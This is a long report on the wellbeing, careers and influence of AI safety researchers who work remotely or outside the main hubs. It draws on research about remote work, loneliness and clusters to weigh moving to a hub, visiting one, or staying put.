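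Lack of structure is the main difficulty in *My trial period as an independent alignment researcher*, whose author had a two-month grant. The author loved the freedom but had to decide every day what to work on, whether they had done enough and whether they could take a day off without feeling guilty. Writing code took less time than expected, but choosing the next step and writing up results took much longer. The Kagoshima researcher also admitted to "dawdling" and got it under control by tracking their time, but only as the money was running out. *My first year in AI alignment*, by another independent researcher, suggests that many people who try independent research encounter "a lack of structure or information".

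People who worry about AI can feel lonely even among friends if none of those friends share the worry. One person outside the Bay Area complained that people nearby offered so little understanding that it was hard to think about AI safety at all. Someone in this position might benefit from a few friends who share the concern.

These accounts can't show how common each problem is. People who write about leaving are probably unusually reflective, and many others must have stopped without telling anyone.

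### Research on remote work and wellbeing

In 2007, Ravi Gajendran and David Harrison combined 46 studies of 12,883 employees and found that working remotely had small, mostly good effects, including more autonomy and less conflict between work and family. Relationships with colleagues suffered only among people who worked remotely for more than about half the week. Gajendran, Ponnapalli and colleagues updated this in *A dual pathway model of remote work intensity* (2024), using 108 studies of 45,288 people. They found that more remote work increased both autonomy, which raised job satisfaction and performance, and isolation, which lowered them. The net effect was slightly positive, even for people who worked remotely most of the time.

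Gallup's global surveys show similarly mixed results. In the 2026 results, 30% of fully remote workers felt engaged in their jobs, compared with 25% of hybrid workers and 24% of people who worked on site but could have worked remotely, according to HR Brew's *World of HR* (2026). Fully remote workers were less likely to report daily stress but reported the most sadness and loneliness. Gallup's *The Remote Work Paradox* suggests that autonomy may explain the higher engagement. Enthusiasm for a project is therefore a poor test of whether remote work is healthy for a researcher, who can enjoy the work and still be unhappy.

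Comparisons like Gallup's are hard to interpret because people partly choose where they work. *Home Alone* (Baktash, 2026) illustrates the problem with repeated surveys of the same German households. In a simple comparison, people who worked from home were less lonely than those who didn't. But when Baktash followed the same people over time, switching to home working made them lonelier. Home workers probably had other advantages, such as better-paid jobs, that hid this effect in the simple comparison.

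Baktash then compared employees who began working from home because of the pandemic with those who didn't. Home working raised loneliness by 0.40 points on a 12-point scale, or about a sixth of a standard deviation. The effect was statistically significant for people who worked entirely from home but not for those who did so part of the time. It was 0.54 points for unmarried people and not significant for married people, parents or introverts. The last survey was in 2021, when restrictions made it hard to meet anyone outside work, so the effect may be smaller in normal times.

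Selection can also happen later, when people who dislike remote work give it up. Baktash cites an experiment at a Chinese call centre in which a quarter of the employees assigned to work from home returned to the office because they were lonely. A survey of those who stayed at home would have missed them. Similarly, a survey asking people who have done independent research for five years how they cope would mostly reach those who were able to cope.

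*Home alone* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026), the largest recent study, uses five American surveys to compare jobs that people can do remotely, such as software engineering, with jobs they can't, such as nursing. It measures changes between 2011–2019 and 2022–2024, which leaves out the worst of the pandemic. Comparing occupations avoids the problem that unhappy people may be more likely to ask to work from home. The surveys covered 588,322 workers, according to CIDRAP's *Another pandemic repercussion*. People in the remote-friendly jobs came to spend about an hour more alone each day than the others, and their psychological distress rose by 0.1 standard deviations more.

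Among people who lived alone, the share who spent an entire day by themselves rose by 7.0 percentage points more in remote-friendly jobs than in other jobs, compared with 0.7 points more among those who lived with family. Distress also rose more in remote-friendly jobs, and this difference was about twice as large for people living alone.

An effect of 0.1 standard deviations is small, but the average includes many people who still went to an office. Simon reports in *Working from home works against mental health* that by 2024, workers in the remote-friendly jobs spent only about 30% of their workdays fully remote. The effect on someone who never sees a colleague could therefore be considerably larger.

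British evidence is more encouraging. Cowan and Spearing (2026), in *Loneliness, Mental Health and the Work-From-Home Revolution*, followed people who had worked in remote-friendly occupations in 2019. These workers became lonelier than others during the pandemic, but the difference had disappeared by 2023, although they still worked remotely much more. Baktash objects that the study measured whether a job could be remote, not whether each person worked from home. But the American study used the same kind of measure and found a lasting effect, so this objection can't explain the disagreement. Perhaps British workers adapted better, or went back to offices for enough of the week.

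Together, the studies suggest that working remotely for part of the week is fairly safe for most people, but full-time remote work is riskier, especially for people who live alone. Nearly all of the studies cover employees, who have a manager and colleagues to message. Independent researchers often have neither, so they face the same risk of loneliness with less feedback and structure.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

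Remote researchers have to plan time with other people, because the company they lose at work doesn't seem to return by itself. Cowan and Jones (2025), in *Social Substitution?*, found that when Americans in remote-friendly jobs began working remotely for an average of 46 more minutes a day, they spent 32 more minutes a day alone. They hardly made up for the lost contact at work by seeing more people from outside their households. Nobody seems to have run a trial of the following remedies among AI safety researchers, so the case for each depends on personal accounts and studies of other workers.

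A regular call with a peer is the easiest support to arrange. Someone who had spent about three years in places with little or no local effective altruism community found that a monthly video chat with the same few people did more for their sense of belonging than reading forums or Slack. A peer can also notice an unclear argument or a missing control, though two beginners may share the same misconceptions. In their last months in the field, the Kagoshima researcher ran a remote writing group for alignment researchers, but it didn't solve the researcher's own problems with direction or money.

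In virtual coworking, people join a video call, say what they plan to do, work in silence and report back at the end. This helps someone who struggles to start work in the morning. It provides little feedback because the others see whether a person worked, but not whether their experiment made sense. It is free and takes no time away from research, so a two-week trial is probably the best way to find out whether it helps.

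A desk in a shared office provides structure and company. *My trial period as an independent alignment researcher* describes a first month of working at home and a second at a local effective altruism office, and says the move "made a lot of difference". Colleagues made the author take breaks, listened to complaints and gave quick feedback. The author also had another month of experience by then, which may account for some of the improvement. Few cities have such an office, but an ordinary coworking space or a library can prevent days without human contact. Two or three days a week may be enough. Baktash cites a field experiment in Bangladesh in which hybrid workers who came in about two days a week felt less isolated from their colleagues, though a room of strangers may not work as well.

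A university group can add technical feedback. Statisticians or machine-learning researchers who have never read an AI safety paper can still spot a badly chosen baseline or too small a sample. A remote researcher could ask to attend the group's weekly seminar and offer to present after a month or two. They would still need someone else to judge whether their research question matters for safety.

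A named supervisor is the best remedy for lack of feedback, and the hardest to find. The Australian and New Zealand respondents ranked lack of mentorship as their second-biggest barrier, just behind the shortage of well-paid local jobs. The Kagoshima researcher wished for a patient mentor who had time for a weekly video call and would decide how the relationship should work, because a beginner wouldn't know. In hindsight, they thought this mentor should have told them to spend a year or two studying whatever AI topics they enjoyed, which a peer would have been much less likely to suggest. Anyone who can't find a supervisor could ask an experienced researcher for less, such as an hour every two months to criticise the plan.

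Collaborators can give some of the same help. In *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, a researcher with a grant for interpretability work concluded that they weren't suited to it. They used their engineering skills to speed up a collaborator's research instead, and later took a job with the UK government's AI task force. Without the collaborator, they might have spent the rest of the grant on work they did badly.

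Deadlines are more useful when another person is waiting. A promise to present at a reading group on Tuesday is harder to postpone than a private goal of finishing by Friday. The write-up of the two-month trial predicted that shared projects would help because people don't want to look lazy in front of a partner. But frequent deadlines, like short grants, favour small, safe experiments. A deadline for a page of notes, including failures, avoids this because the researcher can meet it without a positive result.

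### A sample working week

The week below is for a researcher who lives alone in Warsaw, rents a desk in a shared office and has a supervisor in London.

| Day | Place | Main work | Contact with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Shared office | Choose one question to answer by Friday and start on it | 30-minute call with a peer, lunch at the office |
| Tuesday | Home | Run experiments | Two virtual coworking sessions, sports club in the evening |
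| Wednesday | Shared office | Check results and draw graphs | 45-minute call with the supervisor |
| Thursday | Home | Read, and think with pen and paper | One-hour online reading group, dinner with friends |
| Friday | Shared office | Write a page on what worked and what failed, and send it by 16:00 | 30-minute call with the same peer |

The calls and the reading group take two and three-quarter hours, about 7% of a 40-hour week. The supervisor's call is on Wednesday, when there are some results to discuss and still two days to act on the advice. The researcher stops at a fixed time each day because Baktash found that people who work from home are more likely to work in the evenings. Someone with a partner and children could drop an office day, while a beginner should probably replace one of the peer calls with a second call to the supervisor.

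### Signs that the arrangement is failing

Everyone has bad weeks, so a pattern that lasts a month is more informative. If no experienced person has criticised the work in that time, the researcher lacks feedback, however well the project seems to be going. Changing projects every few weeks is another warning sign, particularly if the researcher switches each time just before they are due to write up the results. A researcher who starts later each day, works into the night and finishes less probably needs more structure, and one who often goes a whole day without speaking to anyone needs company.

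Cancelling calls because there is nothing to show is especially worrying, since it removes help just when the researcher needs it. The peer and the supervisor can agree in advance to hold the call anyway and discuss what went wrong. If the problem remains after a month of trying a suitable remedy, the researcher should consider a bigger change, such as joining a team or taking a job with a manager. Hopelessness, lost sleep or constant anxiety lasting more than a couple of weeks is a reason to see a doctor, since a better timetable may not be enough.

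### People who do better away from a hub

Some researchers live outside a hub because they prefer to. For family reasons, the Kagoshima researcher ruled out moving, and they also didn't want to give up Japanese, weightlifting, martial arts or eight and a half hours of sleep. They regretted their choice of projects and their missed chances to travel, but not staying with their family. Another independent researcher worked part-time to pay the bills and missed some of the community, but valued the freedom to follow a question without worrying about offending a funder. Cheaper rent outside a hub lets researchers work this way for longer.

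Others concentrate better alone. The senior engineers at the online retailer wrote more code when they sat away from their teammates, and the introverts in Baktash's study became no lonelier when they worked at home. Emma Harrington, one of the economists behind the American study, told CIDRAP that remote work's benefits seem to outweigh its drawbacks for only a minority of people. But the harm was concentrated among people living alone, so the average effect is a poor guide for a researcher who lives with a partner.

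A close social scene can also be exhausting. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, an August 2026 post by someone who spent the summer at Constellation, describes Bay Area researchers who work, live and spend their weekends with other AI safety people. Colleagues discussed AI safety at lunch, and housemates worked on AI too. One resident who already found it hard to separate work from personal life burned out quickly and moved back towards a more conventional career. Some other residents felt isolated despite being surrounded by people in the field.

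The post's author likes much of this closeness and says it makes an unusual career less lonely. But they cite a survey of about 80 people working on AI safety and other causes, in which 68% had difficulty switching off from work and 59% reported burnout. The survey doesn't compare hubs with other places, so it isn't evidence that moving away would help. Still, neighbours who prefer to talk about football may be a relief for someone who can't stop thinking about AI risk. Old friends and relatives may also notice that a researcher has become more anxious or harder to talk to, when colleagues who have changed in the same way might not.

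## Whether remote researchers have comparable careers and influence

Some researchers are happier away from a hub, but they may find fewer jobs there or have less influence on the rest of the field. Nobody seems to have measured this directly. Surveys of people who have entered AI safety rarely report results by location, and the best studies of how place affects people's work cover economists, inventors and the staff of a Chinese travel company.

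### What to compare

A fair comparison would take people with similar ability, experience and commitment, some in hubs and some elsewhere, and compare their careers several years later. The most basic outcome is paid work in the field. This includes both permanent jobs and runs of six-month grants, so the comparison should also record how long each job or grant lasts. It should measure seniority separately, because someone can stay employed for ten years without leading a team or choosing what it studies.

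Influence is harder to measure, because citations miss a lot of software, forum posts and private advice. For tools such as Neuronpedia's, it is more useful to ask whether other researchers use them.

The most important outcome for safety is a change in what a company or government does, such as adding a test before it releases a model. Outsiders can rarely trace such a change to a particular person, because companies seldom explain whose argument persuaded them.

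A remote researcher could do well on one measure of career success or influence and badly on another. Someone might write a widely cited paper but have no income secured beyond the next few months, or earn a good salary but have no say in what the team studies.

### What MATS has recorded about its alumni

The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* is the closest thing to direct evidence. It covers 36 fellows who continued their research for four months after the main programme. About 16 worked at a shared AI safety office in London, four at one in Berkeley and 16 remotely. Remote fellows mostly cited visas or personal reasons, though some already lived in the United States and preferred not to be in Berkeley.

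Fellows who couldn't get a visa are an especially good group to study, because immigration rules have little to do with how able or committed a researcher is. The retrospective doesn't report careers by location, however. About five months after the extension, 11 of the 18 survey respondents were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some safety work and three were unemployed. Even if MATS split these responses by location, each group might have only nine people, and a single job offer would change a group's employment rate by 11 percentage points.

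An earlier survey of the same fellows' career plans had 16 replies, mainly from people at the London office. Between 30% and 50% of respondents raised concerns about visas or location, including the shortage of opportunities outside the Bay Area and the lack of remote jobs and local colleagues in places such as India. Remote fellows might have been more worried, or they might already have found a way to manage.

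Larger surveys also don't show how many of the people working in AI safety live outside a hub. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* covers 72 alumni of the first four cohorts, or 46% of the total. In 2024, 49% of the 72 had jobs or internships in alignment, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that about 80% of all alumni work in AI safety or security.

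In late 2025, MATS also asked alumni how the programme had helped them. Of the 123 respondents, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS warns that successful alumni are more likely to respond to the survey. A good remote programme could provide all of these benefits, but connections are probably the hardest to make online.

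MATS has records that could fill part of the gap. Its *Do application features predict post-program publications?* compares fellows' later papers with their education, coding-test scores and experience. MATS could add each fellow's work location during and after the programme to this comparison. At least one other survey of alignment researchers included a question about where they live, but its organisers left nearly all of the answers out of their write-up.

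### Citations by country and university

Publication data record an author's location only as a country or institution. *AI safety*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, covers English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. Articles with an American author averaged 48.1 citations, compared with 37.8 for those with a British author and 50.9 for those with an Australian author. The Australian result is encouraging because the country has no major AI safety hub.

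A few famous papers can raise an average, and older papers have had more time to be cited, so ETO also identifies the most-cited 10% of articles from each year. About 19% of Australia's articles were in this group, compared with 14% of America's, 13% of Britain's and 4% of India's. Results are similarly mixed among the universities with the most articles.

| University | Location | Articles | Citations per article | Share in the most-cited 10% |
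|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon | Pittsburgh | 646 | 90.3 | 20% |
| Tsinghua | Beijing | 588 | 56.5 | 25% |
| MIT | Boston area | 452 | 73.5 | 19% |
| Stanford | Bay Area | 445 | 71.1 | 21% |
| Berkeley | Bay Area | 412 | 84.4 | 21% |

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and MIT seem to get about as much attention as those at Stanford and Berkeley. But these universities are all famous and well funded, and an article with authors in both Pittsburgh and Berkeley counts towards both. ETO also defines AI safety broadly. It lists almost 12,000 articles with American authors, many presumably by people who have never applied for an AI safety job or grant.

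The biggest companies have a clearer advantage. According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for their safety and reliability work than any of the major American universities it tracks. All three are headquartered in a hub, but they also have more computing power, more staff and their own frontier models, which a researcher would not get by moving to Berkeley without joining one of them.

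### How selection can create a gap

Suppose someone did compare movers and stayers, and found that movers were three times as likely to get a job. This could happen even if moving had no effect, because the people who moved may already have been more likely to get a job (a selection effect).

Suppose 1,000 people graduate from a course, and where they live doesn't affect their chance of finding a job. That chance is 40% for the 200 who are highly committed and 5% for the other 800. Half of the highly committed graduates move to a hub, but only 5% of the others do.

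| | Move to a hub | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| Highly committed graduates | 100 | 100 |
| Highly committed graduates who find jobs | 40 | 40 |
| Other graduates | 40 | 760 |
| Other graduates who find jobs | 2 | 38 |
| **All graduates who find jobs** | **42 of 140 (30%)** | **78 of 860 (9%)** |

Movers find jobs much more often than stayers because most movers are highly committed and most stayers aren't. Among highly committed people, 40% of both movers and stayers find jobs.

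The gap would look even larger if the survey recorded where people lived after they started work. Suppose 30 of the 78 stayers who found jobs then moved to a hub to start them. In a survey the following year, 72 of the 170 people in hubs (42%) would have jobs, compared with 48 of the 830 elsewhere (6%), even though moving had not helped anyone find a job.

MATS's publication records have a similar problem. In its sixth cohort, 31 of the 33 fellows who continued to the extension had published at least one paper, compared with 26 of the 42 who left after the main programme. The extension gave fellows more time to finish their work. But at least in the 2024 round, applicants also needed their mentor's endorsement, independent funding and a good research plan, so those accepted were already more likely to publish.

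Researchers can adjust for known differences, such as education or previous papers, but this may not be enough. MATS (2026) found that everything in its application forms explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. A coding test predicted who would be admitted but not how mentors rated them. If the programme that chose these fellows can't measure most of what makes them successful, an outside researcher with only their CVs would also struggle to adjust for it.

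Selection can also make remote work look better than it is. Someone with a strong reputation can leave Berkeley and keep their collaborators, while a beginner who can't find remote work may give up and disappear from the data.

### What happened when economists moved university

One way to reduce selection bias is to follow the same people as they move. Kim, Morse and Zingales (2009) did this in *Are elite universities losing their competitive edge?* for economics and finance professors who had worked at any of 25 leading North American universities between 1970 and 2001. They recorded where each professor worked each year and counted the pages they published, adjusting for co-authors and journal quality.

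In the 1970s, moving to one of the top five economics departments raised a typical professor's output by 1.68 pages a year, a 60% increase on the average of 2.79. By the 1990s, the effect had almost vanished. Of 25 economics departments, 17 made their members significantly more productive in the 1970s and five made them less so. In the 1990s, only two had a positive effect and nine had a negative one.

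Professors at the elite universities were still more productive on average, and their lead had grown. Kim and colleagues conclude that these universities attracted the best researchers but did not make them better. This matches the invented example, in which people at the favoured location do better because of who they are.

Kim and colleagues attribute the change to cheaper communication. In the 1970s, productive colleagues in the same department raised a professor's own output, but by the 1990s they no longer did. Over roughly the same period, the share of elite universities' articles with a co-author at a non-elite university rose from about 32% to 61%. Professors apparently no longer needed to be in the same building to get useful comments or find a collaborator.

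People choose when and where to move, so tracking them across moves doesn't completely remove selection effects. For example, a department might hire someone who is about to publish a series of good papers. Kim and colleagues' results hardly changed when they checked several explanations of this kind and modelled which professors were likely to move and where.

The study is encouraging for a remote researcher with a doctorate and a university job, but less so for a beginner working alone. Everyone in it had once been hired by a leading university, and a professor who left Harvard still had colleagues, students and a salary. Economists publish most of what they know, whereas AI companies keep some of their most useful results private.

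### Whether inventors benefit from large clusters

Research on inventors at first seemed to show that place still matters a great deal. Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, followed 109,846 American inventors. The ten largest computer science clusters contained 69% of the country's inventors in that field. Moretti found that inventors who moved to a city with more people in their field produced more and better patents.

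It is hard to show that the cluster caused the increase, so Moretti tested this in two ways. The first was to check whether the output of inventors who moved rose only after they arrived. The second was to use an instrumental variable, a source of change in cluster size that should be unrelated to local conditions such as a new subsidy. Moretti based it on how many inventors in the same field worked for firms in other cities.

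Wiebe (2026), in *Moretti replication published in AER*, found errors in both tests, and neither showed an effect after Wiebe corrected them. The first test used the wrong model and didn't measure what changed when people moved. The code for the second failed to sort the data by city, so it calculated the instrumental variable incorrectly. The American Economic Review, which had published Moretti's article, accepted Wiebe's criticism for publication.

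Wiebe also questions whether inventors in larger clusters produce better patents. Moretti measured quality with the logarithm of citations. Because zero has no logarithm, the code first added 0.00001 to every count, which made the difference between no citations and one enormous. When Wiebe added 1 instead, as is common, larger clusters were associated with fewer citations rather than more. This may be because big companies in big cities file many minor patents to use in lawsuits.

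Wiebe's results leave open the possibility that clusters help inventors. Inventors in larger clusters still patent more, and Moretti's tests can't show whether the cluster is part of the reason. Coefficient Giving had hired Wiebe to extend Moretti's article because it was the main evidence on technology clusters behind the funder's housing policy grants. A researcher deciding where to live should probably give the article little weight.

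Newer work using a different method does find an effect. Murata and Nakajima (2026), in *Marshall meets Bartik*, report that local inventors' patent output changed when top inventors moved to their area. They used tax differences between American states to identify moves that had less to do with how productive the local inventors already were. Their question differs from Moretti's because the inventors they studied stayed where they were.

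### Why these results conflict

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Kim and colleagues looked at published papers, which anyone can read and discuss by email. Inventors work on products that their employers want to keep secret until they are patented, so they may depend more on local conversation. A large cluster is also different from a few excellent colleagues, since someone can live among thousands of software engineers without learning from any of them.

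An AI safety theorist who posts everything online is in a similar position to an economist in the 1990s, and may lose little by living in Melbourne or Boston. A researcher who studies unreleased models is more like an inventor, because much of what they need to know stays inside a company.

Field and career stage matter too. The professors in Kim's data already knew how to do research, whereas the evidence from software engineers suggests that people who are still learning lose more when they sit apart from their colleagues. Lin and colleagues found only a small difference between remote and local teams in how disruptive their papers were.

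### Promotion without a difference in output

A person can be just as productive away from a hub and still have a worse career. Kim and colleagues cite Paul Oyer's 2006 study of new economics PhDs. The number of good jobs varies from year to year, so equally able graduates may start at very different universities depending on when they enter the job market. Oyer found that starting at a top department had long-lasting career benefits but didn't make people more productive. If AI safety works the same way, a first job at a well-known organisation in London could help someone's career for years, even if they would have done equally good research at home.

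Experiments at the Chinese travel company Trip.com provide more direct evidence on promotion. In the first, published in 2015, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied call-centre staff who had volunteered to work from home. A lottery based on birthdays decided who could do so four days a week. Over nine months, the home workers' performance rose by 13% and they were half as likely to quit. But among people with the same performance, those at home were less likely to be promoted.

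Managers may have overlooked people they rarely saw. Home workers may also have had fewer chances to develop the skills a team leader needs, or may have turned down promotions that would have brought them back to the office. Only the first of these would necessarily be unfair to remote staff.

The second experiment, published in 2024 by Bloom, Ruobing Han and James Liang, had a better result. It covered 1,612 graduate employees, including software engineers and marketing and finance staff. Half could work from home two days a week. This cut the number of them who quit by a third, and their performance reviews and promotions over the next two years were similar to the other half's.

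The two experiments differed in the kind of job as well as the number of days at home, so they don't prove that spending three days a week in the office protects a career. This is still plausible, since managers saw the hybrid workers every week. Neither experiment included people who never came in, but a researcher in Nairobi with a manager in London is more like the call-centre workers than the hybrid workers, and should probably ask how the employer decides on promotions before accepting a job.

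### Some individual careers

Several people have clearly influenced the field while living outside the two main hubs. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician in Israel, has developed a theory of how an agent can learn and make decisions when the world is too complex for any of its hypotheses to be exactly right. She published much of it on the Alignment Forum and has directed AI research at ALTER, an Israeli non-profit. She also had a connection to one of the hubs as a research associate of MIRI in Berkeley.

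Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, describes himself on LessWrong as an alignment researcher in Boston. He studies how the human brain produces motivations and what this could mean for the safety of brain-like AI. Most of his work has appeared as forum posts, including a long introductory series in 2022. He became a research fellow at the California-based Astera Institute but stayed in Boston.

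Daniel Murfet is another strong example of influence from a distance. His ideas about singular learning theory spread from Melbourne, although he had a university salary and years of mathematical training before he turned to alignment.

The researcher in Kagoshima who left the field had neither advantage. They blame their plan and lack of guidance more than their location, but at a hub they might have met someone who would have criticised that plan in the first year.

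Other people believe that moving made a large difference. One respondent in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* said they refined their ideas in ways they "never could've" outside Berkeley. Another joined the shared London office after the programme and now has friends in several organisations who pass on information. A former organiser of effective altruism groups says a six-month fellowship in the Bay Area gave them the contacts, mentor and time they needed to change careers, and can't imagine having managed it without something similar.

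These people can describe what happened to them but not what would have happened if they had lived elsewhere. The respondent in Berkeley also had a mentor, a stipend and a group of other fellows, any of which might have improved their ideas. A well-run programme in another city could perhaps have done the same.

A list of careers also can't show how likely success is. Three successful remote researchers would be impressive if ten people had tried, but discouraging if a thousand had. Nobody knows how many have tried, or how many people moved to Berkeley and went home when they ran out of money.

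All three successful researchers do work that needs little computing power and no access to unreleased models. They also had advanced technical training, or a long record of public writing, before they became well known. Their careers show that a theorist can succeed outside a hub, but they are weaker evidence that someone who wants to run experiments on frontier models can succeed there.

### Which employers hire remotely

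For most people, a career also depends on finding an employer that will let them stay where they are. The best figures cover AI companies in general. FastAIJobs' *Only 13% of AI Startup Jobs Are Remote* (2026) analysed 28,414 vacancies at 1,824 AI start-ups on 1 August 2026. At companies working on language models and generative AI, 6.2% of jobs were remote, about half the average for all AI start-ups.

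Whether a job was remote depended less on the role than on the kind of company. Across all the start-ups, 12.3% of jobs in engineering, research and product development were remote, compared with 16.8% in sales and customer support. FastAIJobs counted a job as on-site if the advertisement gave a city, even if staff could work from home for part of the week. The share of flexible jobs is therefore higher than these figures, but many of those jobs still require staff to live near the office.

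Some hybrid rules allow a long commute. In its 2025 job advertisements, Anthropic generally asked staff to be in an office at least a quarter of the time. A person in another American city could in principle meet this by spending one week a month in San Francisco, if their team agreed. Someone in Lagos would need a US work visa and money for the flights.

Safety non-profits vary more in whether they allow remote work. In spring 2026, the AI safety job board *Jobs* listed an executive operations assistant role at FAR.AI that required five to nine years' experience and was open to remote workers in any country. It also listed a research programme coordinator role at Constellation, based in the Bay Area. A few months later, Kairos advertised a remote job for a research manager. ZipRecruiter (2026), a general jobs site, listed a research engineer job at the Center for AI Safety as on-site in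 San Francisco and classed 11% of the centre's vacancies as remote.

Funders have also opened jobs to remote workers. In an older advertisement, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*, Open Philanthropy described a job assessing grants for technical research. It preferred people in San Francisco but allowed remote work.

These advertisements suggest that operations, management and grantmaking jobs are easier to do remotely than engineering jobs at a laboratory, but they are too few to establish a pattern. Small research groups sometimes make exceptions. In *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF*, someone at the Center on Long-Term Risk said the center preferred summer fellows to come to London but would consider people who couldn't, and had taken one fully remote fellow the year before. That discussion is at least two years old,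 so the policy may have changed.

Better figures on remote vacancies should be easy to produce. In *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, Zurek (2026) sorted three years of AI safety and security vacancies from the 80,000 Hours job board by skill and type of employer. The vacancies came from 540 organisations, though Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute together accounted for 468, or 13%. The job board also lets users filter by city, so someone with the same data could count remote vacancies by role and see whether their share is growing.

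Even that count would miss jobs that employers fill without advertising, which Zurek thinks are especially common at senior levels. Employers may also let someone they trust work remotely when they wouldn't let a stranger do so. An applicant who has already worked well with a team can therefore ask to work remotely even if the advertisement names a city.

Jobs advertised as remote may also have unstated restrictions. An employer may hire only in countries where it can run a payroll, or expect everyone to attend meetings during California working hours. Before applying, candidates should ask which countries are eligible, how often staff must travel and who pays for it. They should also ask whether anyone senior works remotely, because an employer whose managers all work in one office may not yet have had to decide how to promote remote staff.

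## Deciding whether to move, visit or stay

A researcher whose employer or funder will pay them anywhere still has to decide where to live. Besides moving to a hub or staying away, they can visit one for a few weeks each year, which costs much less than moving and can provide some of the same contacts.

### The case for moving

People who favour moving often cite experiences at a hub that they couldn't have planned. *Location Discussion Takeaways* comes from a debate about whether the rationalist community, the social network around LessWrong, should leave the Bay Area. Its author and Habryka, who leads the team behind LessWrong, had each worked for four organisations in the community, which the author thought was possible only because so many members lived nearby. Habryka doubted that he would have relaunched LessWrong without knowing another member socially.

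Someone who spent a summer in Berkeley made a more practical case. They had planned to become an alignment researcher without realising that the main research groups started from very different premises, so they could have spent a long time on one group's approach before deciding it was hopeless. In Berkeley they heard about these disagreements, and about far more fellowships, grants and jobs than at home. People also trusted them more readily, since a stranger in a shared office has already been vetted. The visitor guessed that talking to Bay Area researchers remotely would have provided less than half the benefit.

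A year later, the same person thought they had been overconfident, because much of what they gained had depended on their access to particular offices and on being sociable, and perhaps as many people disliked the Bay Area as liked it. Another person, who had moved from New York and was thriving in Berkeley, wrote in the comments on *Do you love Berkeley, or do you just love Lighthaven conferences?* (2025) that they had heard some people who arrived without a professional connection took years to find good company. The case for moving is therefore much stronger for someone with a job or fellowship waiting than for someone who hopes to find one after arriving.

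### The case for staying

*Do you love Berkeley, or do you just love Lighthaven conferences?* warns that a good visit is a poor guide to what living in a place is like. It describes a typical newcomer, based on several real people, who has a wonderful weekend at a Berkeley conference and moves there. He then finds that half of his new friends live in cities such as Austin, Seattle and New York, and that the rest are often busy. The author had a similar weekend in New York but moved to Boston, because the people they had most enjoyed talking to lived there.

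Many people can't move, or would have to give up too much. *There should be more AI safety hubs* argues that mid-career professionals with established lives can't move as easily as recent graduates, however much they care about AI risk. If the field expects everyone to move, it will lose some of its most experienced recruits. The founder of the Lisbon AI Safety Hub writes in *AI Safety Hub Free Agency* (2026) that many people can't enter the field because they lack the money to move or a passport that would let them stay.

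Staying can also be better for the work. A researcher who already has collaborators, a quiet place to write and a family nearby would lose months to moving and might end up with less time to think. A grant lasts longer where rent is lower.

### Where the two sides disagree

Whether to move or visit depends heavily on how long a beginner needs to work beside experienced researchers, which nobody seems to have tested. Junior software engineers got less feedback when they worked at a distance, which is a reason to move early in a career. But three to five months might be enough to learn how to choose a question and check a result, and a researcher could then continue from home with regular calls.

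People also disagree about how soon their work has to produce results. A beginner who expects the most important decisions about AI within two or three years has a strong reason to join a residential fellowship now, because learning alone is slow and could take most of that time. An experienced researcher who expects the same could lose several months of research time by moving. Someone who thinks those decisions are 20 years away can do a doctorate at the nearest good university or start a local group and still have time to see the results.

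The third disagreement is about what is best for the field. *There should be more AI safety hubs* argues that the British and Bay Area communities already have different priorities and that the resulting debate improves both. Spreading out could also bring in people the current hubs never reach. The founder of the Lisbon hub counts only seven AI safety communities in all of Africa, fewer than in the Netherlands, and none in South Korea, a major supplier to the AI industry. In the comments on *Dorms for AI safety*, someone who lives in both London and Beijing regrets that people don't flock to China as they do to Berkeley.

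Researchers in ordinary university departments might also win over sceptical colleagues. Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, told Transformer that academics had regarded alignment researchers with suspicion, as if they were trying to recruit people to a religion. A researcher in the same department can probably overcome that suspicion more easily than one in an office in Berkeley.

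The opposing argument is that concentration is so useful that new hubs would do harm by drawing people away from existing ones. *There should be more AI safety hubs* concedes that this is possible. But the person deciding may have different interests from the field. For example, a graduate in Nairobi may learn the most by leaving, even if the local group loses its best organiser.

### What short meetings achieve

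In early 2012, Harvard Medical School offered grants for new uses of medical imaging and required applicants to attend one of three evening events. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues used these events to test whether meeting in person leads to collaboration (*A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, 2017). They randomly divided 402 researchers among 12 rooms, where people spent 90 minutes explaining their ideas to each other beside posters. Afterwards, everyone received a booklet with all the participants' posters and contact details, so they had the same written information about people in other rooms as about people in their own.

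Of the pairs who were in the same room, 0.28% applied for a grant together, compared with 0.16% of pairs who attended on the same night but in different rooms. That is a 75% increase, but only 19 same-room pairs applied together, and Boudreau and colleagues would have expected 11 if sharing a room had no effect. The result was only just statistically significant. If the estimate is right, about one participant in 25 gained a collaborator from the evening. The effect was about a third as large as the difference associated with working at the same hospital.

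The participants already worked for Harvard or its affiliated hospitals, mostly on two campuses three miles apart. Working in the same city evidently hadn't brought all the suitable pairs together. Someone who moves to Berkeley and waits to run into people may therefore gain less than a visitor who arranges 20 meetings in two weeks.

Evidence on larger meetings comes from the American Political Science Association's 2012 conference in New Orleans, which was cancelled because of a hurricane less than 48 hours before it was due to start. The organisers had already published the programme, so researchers could identify the people who would have met. *Lost in the Storm* (Campos, Leon and McQuillin, 2018) used data on 17,467 academics to compare participants in this and earlier years with those at a similar conference that went ahead every year.

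The cancellation reduced a participant's chance of later writing a paper with another participant by 2.4 percentage points, a relative drop of 16%. The loss was clear only for co-authors at different institutions, the kind a remote researcher needs. Campos and colleagues found no clear change in the total number of papers people published, perhaps because participants found other co-authors. But when people from the cancelled meeting did write together, their papers appeared in journals ranked five places lower on average than papers by people who had been able to meet.

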